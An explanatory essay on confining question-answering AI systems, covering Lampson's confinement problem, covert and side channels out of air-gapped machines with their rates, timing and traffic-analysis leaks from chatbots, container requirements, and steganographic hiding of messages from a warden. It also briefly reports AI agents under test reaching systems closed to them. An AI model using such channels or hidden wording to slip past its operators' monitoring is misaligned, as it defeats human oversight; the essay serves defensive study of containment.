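# How an AI confined to answering questions could still influence the outside world

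## What is a confined AI, and what counts as influence from inside?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. It is not allowed a network connection, a robot arm or a bank account. A confined AI is an AI inside a container, which is the hardware, software and rules that enforce these limits. In slides on computer security for advanced AI, Babcock lists what a container has to guarantee: it runs only the code its builders want, in the places they want, has no unexpected input or output channels, and keeps accurate logs.

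Developers confine an AI because they don't trust it. It may be able to answer hard questions, but they may have no reliable way to check what goals its training gave it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle as a way to use such a system anyway, and thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, studied containers as a way to test AIs safely. A prudent team tests an AI before using it, but once the AI is as intelligent as a person, the test itself may be unsafe, because some natural goals would give the AI a reason to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

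Researchers still propose AIs that only answer questions. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would combine a model of the world with a question-answering machine and have no agency of its own. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites this proposal and asks why a system that capable would not interfere with its containment.

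A hypothetical laboratory has 32 candidate compounds, numbered 1 to 32, and can make only one this month. The chemists load what they know about the compounds onto a computer with no network connection and ask the AI on it which one to make first. The screen shows a number, and the chemists make that compound. They do not know whether the AI shares their goal. They also cannot easily check its answer, because they asked it only after being unable to rank the compounds themselves.

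### Lampson's customer, service and owner

The technical groundwork is older than most of the worry about AI. In the early 1970s, many users ran programs on one shared computer, and a user might want to run a program that belonged to someone else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) calls the program that requests work the customer, the program that does the work the service, and whoever the service belongs to the owner. The service cannot do the work without the customer's confidential data. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it can pass information only to the customer.

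Lampson listed all the leaks he could think of. Some are crude. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. A service can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or send it in a message to a program the owner controls. It can also put the data in a temporary file, which it has good reason to create anyway, and let the owner read the file before it disappears.

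People still learn from his stranger examples. Suppose a computer blocks programs from reading a file while another program has it open for writing. Any program with access to a file can then test whether it is busy or free by trying to open it. To send data this way, the service needs three files that the owner's program can also open: one for the bit of data, one for "ready" and one for "received". The service makes the data file busy for a 1 or leaves it free for a 0, then makes the "ready" file busy. The owner's program detects this, tests the data file, and makes the "received" file busy. Both programs then reset the files and repeat the process for the next bit. The service can therefore send a stream of data without writing anything into a file.

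A service can send a signal with even less access than that, by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use. Another program running at the same time can detect the pattern from how much the machine slows down.

A service can also leak information through its bill, because its owner must receive a copy to get paid. If the service calculates the amount, it can choose between charging $41.37 and $41.38 to send a signal to an owner who knows the code. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more.

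He sorted the leaks into three classes:

- Storage channels are places, such as files and file locks, that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. For an oracle the counterpart is the declared output, the answer it is meant to give.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for passing information at all, such as the load on the machine.

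Lampson set a handful of rules to prevent these leaks. He assumed that the service keeps no memory between calls. Under that assumption, *total isolation*, in which the service calls no other program, is enough. It is also unworkable, because asking the operating system for a file is a call, and even the operating system's routine moving of data in and out of memory can leak. *Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting the service call another program if the customer trusts that program or if that program is also confined.

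*Masking* deals with the bill and the machine load. It requires the caller, rather than the service, to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders already handle bills this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the vendor can turn down the job. For the machine load, the operating system has to enforce the caller's specification, for instance by slowing the service down or generating spurious disk traffic.

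Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also said that enforcement might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting how much the covert channels can carry as a less demanding alternative for customers who accept some leakage. Engineers still use this approach. *AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system for AI agents, sends requests out in fixed time windows and pads outputs to fixed sizes. Its designers claim only to have narrowed covert channels to something an operator can model and monitor, not to have removed them. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats Lampson's rules as the minimum requirements for confining an AI.

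The meaning of "covert" has shifted a little since 1973. The glossary entry *covert channel* from NIST, the US standards agency, requires "two cooperating entities" that use the path to get around a security policy. So a covert channel is a path that wasn't meant for communication but that a sender uses on purpose. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information, whether or not anyone intends it to. NIST's entry *Side-Channel Attack* mentions timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions.

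The same hardware can be a side channel or a covert channel. A cooling fan that speeds up whenever the processor works hard is a side channel, because a listener learns something about the computation. The fan becomes a covert channel if an AI uses it to send Morse code, an example from Yampolskiy in *The AI containment problem*.

### Bits and capacity

Lampson measured leaks in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of the 32 compounds carries 5 bits, because five such questions are enough to identify it. The first could be whether the compound's number is above 16, which leaves 16 candidates either way. The next four answers reduce these to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

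Picking one of *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, where log₂ *N* is the number of times one can halve *N* before reaching 1. The cents on a bill can take 100 values, so they carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is well within Lampson's estimate.

The AI's answer to the laboratory can carry at most five bits, and it carries less on average when the chemists can partly predict it. Suppose they were already 90% sure that the AI would name compound 7, and thought the other 31 equally likely to share the remaining 10%. The average information in an answer is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, where *p* is the probability of each option, which here is about 0.96 bits. The AI can still name any of the 32 compounds, but on most days the chemists learn very little from its answer.

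The count also depends on what an observer can tell apart. If the AI may decline to answer, there are 33 possible outcomes instead of 32, and the maximum rises from 5 bits to 5.04. If it can also choose how long to wait, and the observer can reliably distinguish eight different delays, the waiting time adds another 3 bits. A designer who counted only the 32 numbers that can appear on the screen would miss these extra bits.

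Real channels are noisy. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably despite the noise, in bits per use or bits per second. Suppose each use of a channel sends a 0 or a 1, and noise flips that digit 11% of the time. The receiver cannot trust any single digit, but the sender can compensate by adding redundancy. The simplest way is to send each digit three times and have the receiver take the majority, though better codes can achieve the same reliability with fewer extra digits. The best possible codes for this channel deliver about half a bit of reliable information per use.

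This is why Lampson did not rely on noise to block messages. He wrote that a suitable code can get a message through however small the service's effect on the machine's performance, as long as the effect is not zero. The smaller the effect, the more slowly the message gets through.

The standard measure of a covert channel is its capacity per use, which *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) credits to work by Millen in 1987. Multiplying that capacity by the number of uses per second gives the channel's rate. Even one reliable bit a minute adds up to 1,440 bits in a day, enough to name one of 32 compounds 288 times, at five bits each.

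### What changes when the service is an AI

In *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied Lampson's problem to AI. He was taking up a question that the philosopher David Chalmers had called "leakproofing". Yampolskiy's version of the problem is to restrict an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement has authorised the exchange. He offered his protocol as a way to delay harm while people get some benefit from the machine, and did not promise that the confinement would hold forever.

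The wording stays close to Lampson's, but the purpose has changed. Lampson wanted to keep a customer's data secret from an owner. Yampolskiy wants to confine a superintelligent agent to stop it from harming humankind, and that harm need not involve a secret.

Lampson had noticed this other danger but set it aside. He wrote that a service can injure its customer in two ways: it may leak the customer's data, or it may fail to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to bad performance other than certifying the program, but he noted that incorrect outputs, unlike a leak, at least leave the customer with evidence.

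That is little consolation to the laboratory. If the AI names compound 19 and it turns out to be useless, the chemists learn only that one candidate failed, which happens all the time. If the compound turns out to be good enough, they have no complaint to make, even if the AI named it for a reason unrelated to their question and an honest adviser might have named a different one.

Lampson's rules do not help here because they only stop the service from passing information to anyone except its caller. They do not restrict what the service tells the caller, since telling the caller things is its job. A confined AI can influence the outside world through its caller, so an oracle that satisfied every one of Lampson's rules would still give a number to people with a laboratory. Masking cannot cover that number either, because the chemists would have to determine the answer in advance, and then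 the oracle would have nothing to tell them.

Lampson's service leaks information to its owner, who knows the code and is waiting for the signal. A confined AI might have an accomplice outside, another AI system that can read its signals, or no recipient at all. Information flowing in also matters. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* warns of "information in-leaking", in which an AI learns enough about the outside world to find weaknesses it can exploit.

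Later definitions make the change explicit. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) sets two conditions on a "contained machine", using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves left and right along a tape. The machine must not reveal classified information as it works, for example by encoding it in those movements. Its output must also not lead to a later action, by anyone, that compromises the information. Lampson's rules have no equivalent of this second condition, which covers what other people do after reading the answer. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines confinement without reference to information, as whatever designers build into an AI to limit its effects on everything outside it, so that it cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage.

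### Escape and influence

Discussions of boxed AI often conflate escape with influence. An AI escapes when it runs or acts outside its container, for example as a copy on somebody else's server or through a network request that the container should have blocked. It influences the world when a different choice of output, with everything else held fixed, would have changed what happens. If chemists order different reagents and make a different substance because the AI answered 19 instead of 7, it has influenced the world without leaving the computer.

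By that definition every useful answer has influence, and the chemists want it to. They have reason to fear influence that serves some end other than theirs, but they can't tell the two apart by looking at the number on the screen.

Escape is the easier of the two to define, and recent work has gone some way towards proving that it can't happen. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study the layer of ordinary software between an AI and the systems it can act on. They assume nothing about the AI, treating it as a procedure that may return any value the interface accepts. They prove that for every such value the software allows only effects that comply with a fixed policy, so the guarantee holds whatever the AI wants and however clever it is.

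The paper acknowledges limits to its proof, which assumes that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. The proof therefore does not cover bugs in the operating system or flaws in the hardware. It also does not cover truthfulness or non-deception. In the laboratory example, a proof of this sort could establish that nothing except a whole number from 1 to 32 ever reaches the screen. It would not establish which number appears or why, because all 32 comply with the policy.

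AI already commonly influences people without having to escape. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at people who ask chatbots whether to leave a relationship or change careers, and argues that if many people defer to the same few systems, the companies behind them gain disproportionate influence over people's values and judgments. The companies can gain this influence without any chatbot having a plan of its own, but a scheming oracle would exert influence the same way, through answers that people act on.

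Influence can also lead to escape, as when the AI talks an operator into opening the container. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) accordingly list social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) alongside information leakage and cyberattacks from inside in their guidelines for container software.

### Three questions for any channel

Channels out of a container differ in whether they need a cooperating receiver outside, how many bits they carry, and what those bits can change. These differences are so large that arguing about "leaks" in general is unproductive.

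A covert channel carries a message only if someone outside is listening and can decode it, so some channels can be ruled out in some settings, however large their capacity. A bill with a message in its cents is harmless if the owner does not know the code, and a fan tapping out Morse code in an empty room has no effect. The declared output, however, needs no accomplice, because the chemists are already reading the screen and intend to act on what they see.

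The number of bits limits how finely the AI can steer. With 5 bits it can select among at most 32 outcomes, however intelligent it is. Similarly, the total data it leaks cannot exceed the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. A designer can calculate these limits without knowing anything about the AI's goals, which is much of the appeal of short answers.

Counting leaked bits doesn't measure how much each bit matters. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's customer and owner and supposes that the service and its owner can both reason about what matters. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of a customer's file rather than another, but a reasoning service can pick out the single most damaging fact, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the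 owner can work out which fact the service would pick, the service can pass it on with one bit and no prior agreement.

By this argument, limiting a channel's capacity limits harm only if the sender does not reason strategically, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over thousands of records, but it requires closing the channel almost completely when the harm depends on a single yes or no.

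Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns secrets passing to an outsider, but the point about stakes also applies to an oracle when no outsider is involved. Suppose that 31 of the laboratory's 32 compounds are harmless, but compound 19 gives off a poisonous gas during synthesis. The AI has worked this out and the chemists have not. Naming compound 19 takes 5 bits, the same as naming any of the others.

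## Can the computer leak signals nobody meant it to send?

When a processor computes a number to show on the laboratory's screen, it also changes its surroundings. Each step switches transistors on and off, which takes electric current. Changing currents give off radio waves, and nearly all the electricity the processor uses becomes heat. A heavier workload draws more power and makes the fan spin faster, which makes more noise and shakes the case a little. These effects vary with the work, so anyone who can measure them learns something about what the computer is doing.

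Attackers used unintended signals to steal encryption keys long before many people worried about confined AIs. In *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023) trace the method to work by Kocher in 1996. They give the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Some chips running RSA do one operation when a digit of the secret key is 0 and two when it is 1. An observer who records the chip's power consumption can see the difference and work out the key digit by digit.

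A longer computation delays the answer, so whoever is waiting can learn something about the computation from the delay. Programs that share a machine also compete for its resources, which is how Lampson's service could signal by slowing the whole computer down. Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, give an even simpler example. Suppose a user with access to secrets creates a file named "agents". When a user without that access tries to create a file with the same name, the attempt fails, and the second user learns that the file exists.

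If the laboratory's AI could control its own workload, it could turn several of these side channels into covert channels.

### How fast the physical channels are

The laboratory's computer has an air gap, meaning that no network, wired or wireless, connects it to the outside. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether a program can send data across such a gap by putting one on an isolated computer, having it vary something physical, and trying to read the signal with a nearby device. Park and colleagues collected the results, and the table lists a selection from slowest to fastest.

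| What carries the signal | Highest rate reported | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Temperature sensor in a neighbouring computer |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 m | Phone microphone |
| Fan vibration | 0.5 bits per second | about 2 m | Accelerometer |
| Radio waves from the memory bus | 1–2 bits per second | 1–1.5 m | Phone |
| Hard-disk noise | 3 bits per second | 2 m | Microphone |
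| Current in the power line | 10 bits per second | Length of the line | Tap on the building's wiring |
| Power-supply noise | 50 bits per second | 5 m | Phone |
| Radio waves from the graphics card | 100–400 bits per second | 1–7 m | Phone with an FM receiver |
| Hard-disk indicator light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | Optical sensor |

The fastest channel is 1.8 million times as fast as the slowest, but the difference hardly matters for a small secret. Sending the 5 bits needed to identify a compound would take 37.5 minutes by heat, 20 seconds by fan noise, and about a thousandth of a second by indicator light.

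These channels could carry a password or a short instruction, but they are a poor way for the AI to escape by copying itself. If the model took up 100 gigabytes, the indicator light would have to flicker at its top speed for more than six years to transmit it.

The rates are also best cases. They assume that nothing interferes between sender and receiver, and according to the survey, a sender trying to stay unnoticed would often do considerably worse. The survey's comparison of the channels allows 10 to 100 seconds to send 256 bits through the disk light, which would take less than a tenth of a second at 4,000 bits per second. A phone camera, which is much more likely to be in an office than a dedicated optical sensor, can read the same light at only about 120 bits per second.

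Every experiment also needs a receiver nearby. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* considers it very unlikely that a secure computer would stand in view of a hidden camera without anyone noticing the camera or the flashing lights. This is a good objection to the optical channels but a weaker one to sound and radio. Park and colleagues note that many secure sites let staff bring in phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off, which leaves the microphone available as a receiver.

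Known attacks on isolated networks have mostly relied on much more ordinary methods than leaked signals. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) cites a count of more than 17 hacking toolkits built to attack air-gapped networks, many of which travelled on USB drives. After one of them, Agent.btz, infected a classified US military network in 2008, the Defense Department banned removable flash drives from its computers. Guri's examples of covert physical channels come from research rather than real thefts, and he ran many of the laboratory demonstrations himself.

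There is little public evidence of real attacks through covert channels of any kind. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that for years nobody would say whether a malicious party had ever tried to use one, because the subject was so sensitive. When the security expert Bob Morris answered the question at a workshop in the 1990s, he said only "Yes."

An AI has one advantage over the malware in these experiments, which is that the laboratory installs it on the isolated machine. Getting malware onto such a machine is usually the hard part for an attacker. But malware can give the processor whatever work produces the right signal. A language model does much the same arithmetic for every word it writes, so it has little control over the hardware unless its operators also let it run programs.

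### A circuit that became a radio

In each of the experiments above, a person had thought of the channel first. In 2002, a search procedure with no understanding of physics found a channel that its designers had not considered.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one. He built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches. An evolutionary algorithm generated wirings, tested each one on the real board, kept those that scored best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation.

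The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on frequency and steady oscillation would have given the search no guidance at first. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each measurement lasted two-thousandths of a second, and the signals stayed steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Nobody had included a radio receiver among the parts, but the algorithm kept whatever scored well.

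Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some of the working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because the oscilloscope formed part of the circuit. When he replaced the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

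The circuits in the evolved radio experiment received a signal through an input that no one had planned. Such an input is also a problem for containing an AI, which could use it to learn about the outside world. The experiment does not show that a boxed AI could build itself a transmitter, as people sometimes claim, because the circuits only received a signal and had no message to send.

The algorithm's freedom to rewire analogue parts also matters. Ordinary digital chips force every signal to a clear 0 or 1, which hides most, but not all, of the odd physical behaviour that the search exploited. Bird and Layzell describe an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved a circuit on a small corner of a commercial programmable chip to tell a 1,000 Hz tone from a 10,000 Hz one. The circuit had none of the timing components an engineer would have used, and seems to have relied on a subtle electrical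 property of the chip that digital designers normally ignore.

### What the arrival time can carry

An AI could send a signal through the timing of its answer, without any unusual physics. Suppose it may answer the chemists' question at any time within an hour. An observer with an ordinary watch can distinguish 3,600 possible arrival times, one for each second. If the AI can choose freely among them, the arrival time can carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8, bits, more than twice the 5 bits in the answer itself.

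If the AI chooses the compound and, independently, the second at which it answers, the two choices together carry up to 16.8 bits. If equipment can time the answer to a thousandth of a second, the arrival time alone could carry 21.8 bits.

The remedy is to release the answer at a fixed time. The AI sends its number to a simple device that it cannot influence, and the device shows the number at ten o'clock whether the AI took ten seconds or fifty minutes, so the arrival time carries no information. If the AI hasn't finished by ten, the device has to show something else. That makes 33 possible outcomes instead of 32, but the AI still can't choose when the answer appears.

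This means the chemists have to wait an hour for an answer that may have been ready almost at once. They also have to keep the rest of the machine from revealing when the AI finished. If the fan slows down at that moment, anyone in the room can hear it, even if the screen doesn't show the answer until ten o'clock. To hide this, the computer would have to do dummy work until then.

### What encrypted chatbot replies reveal

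Most people use AI over a network, where strangers can observe the traffic. Encryption hides the words but usually not their length. With the encryption that protects most web traffic, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). A chatbot typically sends its reply in small pieces as it writes, so an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each packet.

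If the laboratory consulted its AI over such a connection, the reply "7" would be one character shorter than the reply "19", so an eavesdropper could tell whether the AI had named one of the nine compounds with single-digit numbers. If all 32 answers were equally likely, the length would reveal about 0.86 bits on average. Writing the first nine numbers as 01 to 09 would fix the leak.

Longer replies leak much more. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers only on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

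For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms. Packet sizes revealed more than timing in most cases. For one large Mistral model, classifiers scored almost perfectly using packet sizes alone, but only 64% using timing alone.

An eavesdropper looking for rare conversations most needs to avoid false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, if one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without flagging any innocent ones. They extrapolated this from a test set in which the target conversations were much more common, and they warn that real traffic may be less favorable to an eavesdropper. They also tested only one topic, and an eavesdropper would need to train a new classifier for each topic.

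*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises work by Weiss and colleagues, who inferred the length of each word fragment from packet sizes and used a language model to guess the text. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. In a benchmark the paper also summarises, traffic analysis identified the model behind a reply with 97.7% accuracy, averaged so that common and rare models counted equally.

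Response speed also leaks information. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review, describes services in which a small model drafts the next few words and a larger one checks them. Predictable text passes the check more often and so arrives faster, which lets an attacker estimate how predictable a hidden conversation is. Many services also store computations from recent prompts and reuse them. A prompt that matches a stored one gets a quicker reply, so an attacker can guess what someone else typed, submit the guess, and use the delay to check it.

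The leaks from these models are unintended side effects of ordinary features that make replies faster or cheaper. But a model could also signal deliberately by choosing words that affect packet sizes, and the receiver could be anywhere along the network route instead of a few metres from the machine.

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length filler to each piece of a reply. In tests on one model, the filler lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending word fragments in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% on the same model from another provider. Mixing in fake packets had a similar effect but required two to three times the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or chose a model on which these defences were unusually weak, and grouping the fragments worked much better on most others. They judge that the filler probably makes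 the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) explains that partial defences still leak a lot of information because packet sizes, bursts and delays are related, so an eavesdropper who loses one clue can use the others. A defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole, which uses more bandwidth or makes the user wait.

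### How slow a leak has to be

If closing every channel is impractical, a designer can try to slow down the ones that remain. The US Defense Department included this approach in its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The criteria applied to computers that held information at several levels of secrecy and had some users who weren't cleared to see all of it.

The Orange Book called a covert channel fast if it carried more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) sets out the requirements for the different classes of system. From class B2 upwards, designers had to avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second, and the system had to be able to record attempts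 to use any faster than 0.1 bits per second. The same limits applied to timing channels only from class B3.

Millen describes the limits as guidelines that kept changing, and he pokes fun at the 100-bit figure, which came from teletype machines that had nearly disappeared by the time he wrote. He points out that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are almost impossible to avoid. He also gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in about eight and a half minutes at the supposedly acceptable rate of one bit per second.

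The limits are useless for the laboratory because a channel running at 1 bit per second can transmit the identity of a compound in five seconds, and one running at 0.1 bits per second can do it in fifty.

Proctor and Neumann thought that almost no installation should accept a covert channel just because it was slow. Noise doesn't make a channel much safer, since the sender can overcome it by repeating the message. In their example, a channel carries a thousandth of a bit per second and gets each bit wrong a quarter of the time, yet a spy can be 99% sure of the answer to one yes-or-no question after about five hours.

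They allowed a few exceptions. A slow leak does no harm if the information will be out of date before it gets out, as with some battlefield data. It may also be tolerable if stealing the information through the channel would cost more than the information is worth. An AI's operators could rarely count on these exceptions, because they would have to know in advance what the AI might send.

### What it costs to close the channels

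Under Lampson's rule of masking, the customer, not the service, determines what goes into a channel. The rule also covers physical channels. Releasing the answer at a fixed time, such as ten o'clock, masks when the computer finished. Running the computer at full load all day would mask its heat, fan noise and power draw, but it would waste a lot of electricity.

Shielding blocks signals between the computer and a receiver. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure, blocks radio waves. Guri also lists soundproofing, temperature control and vibration damping. No single barrier blocks every signal. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which slowly changing magnetic fields from a processor passed through a Faraday cage, though sensors could detect them only within about a metre and a half.

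Operators can also remove the parts that make signals, such as loudspeakers, but then the computer can't play sound, and the fan and power supply still make noise. Guri also suggests monitoring the room for unusual emissions, but this produces many false alarms because ordinary computers and screens nearby give off signals all the time.

Proctor and Neumann describe a system in which each level of secrecy has its own computer, with no electronic connection to the others. Because the levels share no hardware, there are no covert channels between them, but people have to carry data from one machine to another or retype it. This makes the system slow and expensive, and the complicated procedures create new opportunities for mistakes and deliberate leaks.

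They proposed a compromise in which each processor handles only one level and the levels share specially designed disks and network equipment. Millen reports that nobody built their design for a shared disk server. He suspects potential sponsors preferred to keep believing it couldn't be done.

Time is the hardest thing to control on a shared machine. According to the Purdue notes, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 by proposing to give every program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own work, so that it couldn't tell when another program had slowed it down. Lipner wasn't sure this was possible, because users can still look at a real clock. He concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system down unreasonably and might be impossible while programs shared hardware.

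One rule Lipner endorsed for storage channels gives every new file the secrecy level of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that this rule could open a new channel while closing others.

Later engineers settled for making clocks less useful. Millen describes "fuzzy time", in which the system reports the time with small random errors. Another system had a setting that added a delay to every request a program made to the operating system. Turning it up could slow the covert channels as much as the operator liked, but it also slowed all the legitimate work.

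Recent work suggests that Lipner, who was talking about closing every channel, was too pessimistic about individual ones. *Mirage* (2026) tackles only one known channel, the stored-prompt leak, by delaying fast replies so that an attacker can't recognise them. In tests on a small language model, delaying every such reply gave a response time of 476 milliseconds. A more selective setting cut this to 44 milliseconds, and attackers who had to pick the right prompt from a set of candidates still did no better than guessing.

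The laboratory is in a better position than Lipner's computer centre because its machine runs one program for one group of people. It can use separate hardware, a shielded room and a fixed release time, which would deal with most of the channels described here. A company that runs a large model on thousands of shared processors, for millions of users who expect quick answers, couldn't take any of these measures without making the service much less useful.

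### Why an air gap is not a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container in which developers could test an AI they don't understand:

- It prevents unintended inputs and outputs. This rules out internet access, but also radio interference, traces of deleted files on a disk, and anything the AI stores in one test and finds again in the next.
- It keeps the AI from altering its own logs, so that developers who inspect the AI see what it actually computed.
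- It runs reliable checks and shuts the AI down if something is wrong. The AI must not be able to remove these checks or examine them closely.
- It makes every test repeatable. The same inputs must give the same result, with any randomness coming from a number that the developers supply.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It isolates tests from one another, even when they run on the same hardware.

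The fourth requirement would help with the problem that the evolved radio illustrates. If developers run a test twice with the same inputs and get different results, something they don't know about has influenced the computation.

An air gap helps meet the first requirement by reducing the number of channels, but it does very little for the others. It does not stop an AI from falsifying the results of its own test or altering the hardware so that something survives the reset, which is the main reason Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy find it insufficient. They add that an AI could still produce radio signals by adjusting details of its computation, and that the technology for suppressing such signals is rare outside the military.

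They also worry that developers, inconvenienced by an air gap, may connect something that should have stayed disconnected just to get around a technical problem. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems that their operators believed were closed to them.

Software barriers have a poor record as well. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that within the previous two years, researchers had found critical flaws in every major product for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, and were still finding more. The paper therefore recommends several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole container, and alarms that go off when the AI gets through the first. It regards even a good container as a tool for testing and improving AIs, not as a long-term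 way to control a dangerous one.

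## Can an ordinary-looking answer carry a hidden message?

Suppose the laboratory has shielded its machine and releases every answer at ten o'clock. The chemists still need to see the answer itself. If the AI adds a paragraph to explain its choice, that paragraph could carry a second message, because the same explanation can be written in many ways and the AI can use the wording it picks as a signal.

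Steganography means hiding one message inside another so that nobody notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable, but anyone can still see that somebody has sent one. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, mention the old tricks of invisible ink and of love letters in which the first letter of each sentence spells out a secret.

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the standard example of hidden communication. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in code. They need messages that look innocent and still carry the plan.

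Simmons also showed that the bits used to prove a message is genuine can carry a hidden message. The sender attaches these check bits, which only somebody with the right key could compute. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises his result that a sender with *r* check bits can use *l* of them for a hidden message, leaving *r* − *l* to prove that the message is genuine. The visible text stays the same. With 20 check bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing them. If Alice uses 5 of the 20 to name one of 32 compounds, the forger's chance rises to one in 32,768, and the warden has no easy way to notice the change.

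In the laboratory, the AI is in Alice's position and the chemists are in the warden's. They are worse off than he is because they want the AI's answers, whereas he could stop all the letters and lose nothing.

### What theory proves about undetectable messages

Even if a message reads normally, a warden can look for hidden content by counting words. Suppose an ordinary writer uses "start" 80% of the time and "begin" 20% of the time. Alice uses "start" for a 0 and "begin" for a 1. If her hidden message has about as many 0s as 1s, she uses "begin" about half the time, far more often than an ordinary writer would.

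In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how far such a sender departs from ordinary writing. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, set it out as follows. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that a writer with nothing to hide produces the text *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. The measure is the relative entropy between the two:

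*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) × log₂(*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)), summed over every possible text *x*.

The fraction compares how likely an ordinary writer is to produce the text with how likely a sender is to produce it. The logarithm converts this ratio into bits of evidence, and the sum averages those bits over the texts an ordinary writer would produce. If *D* is zero, which Cachin called perfect security, the two kinds of writing have exactly the same probabilities, and no statistical test can tell them apart, however much computing power the warden has.

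For Alice's two words, *D* is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. By definition, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages. After one choice between the two words, the warden must miss at least 82% of them. After twenty independent choices, *D* is about 5.6 bits and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 2%. A sender with slightly wrong habits can therefore send a short message without much risk of detection, but the risk grows as the message gets longer.

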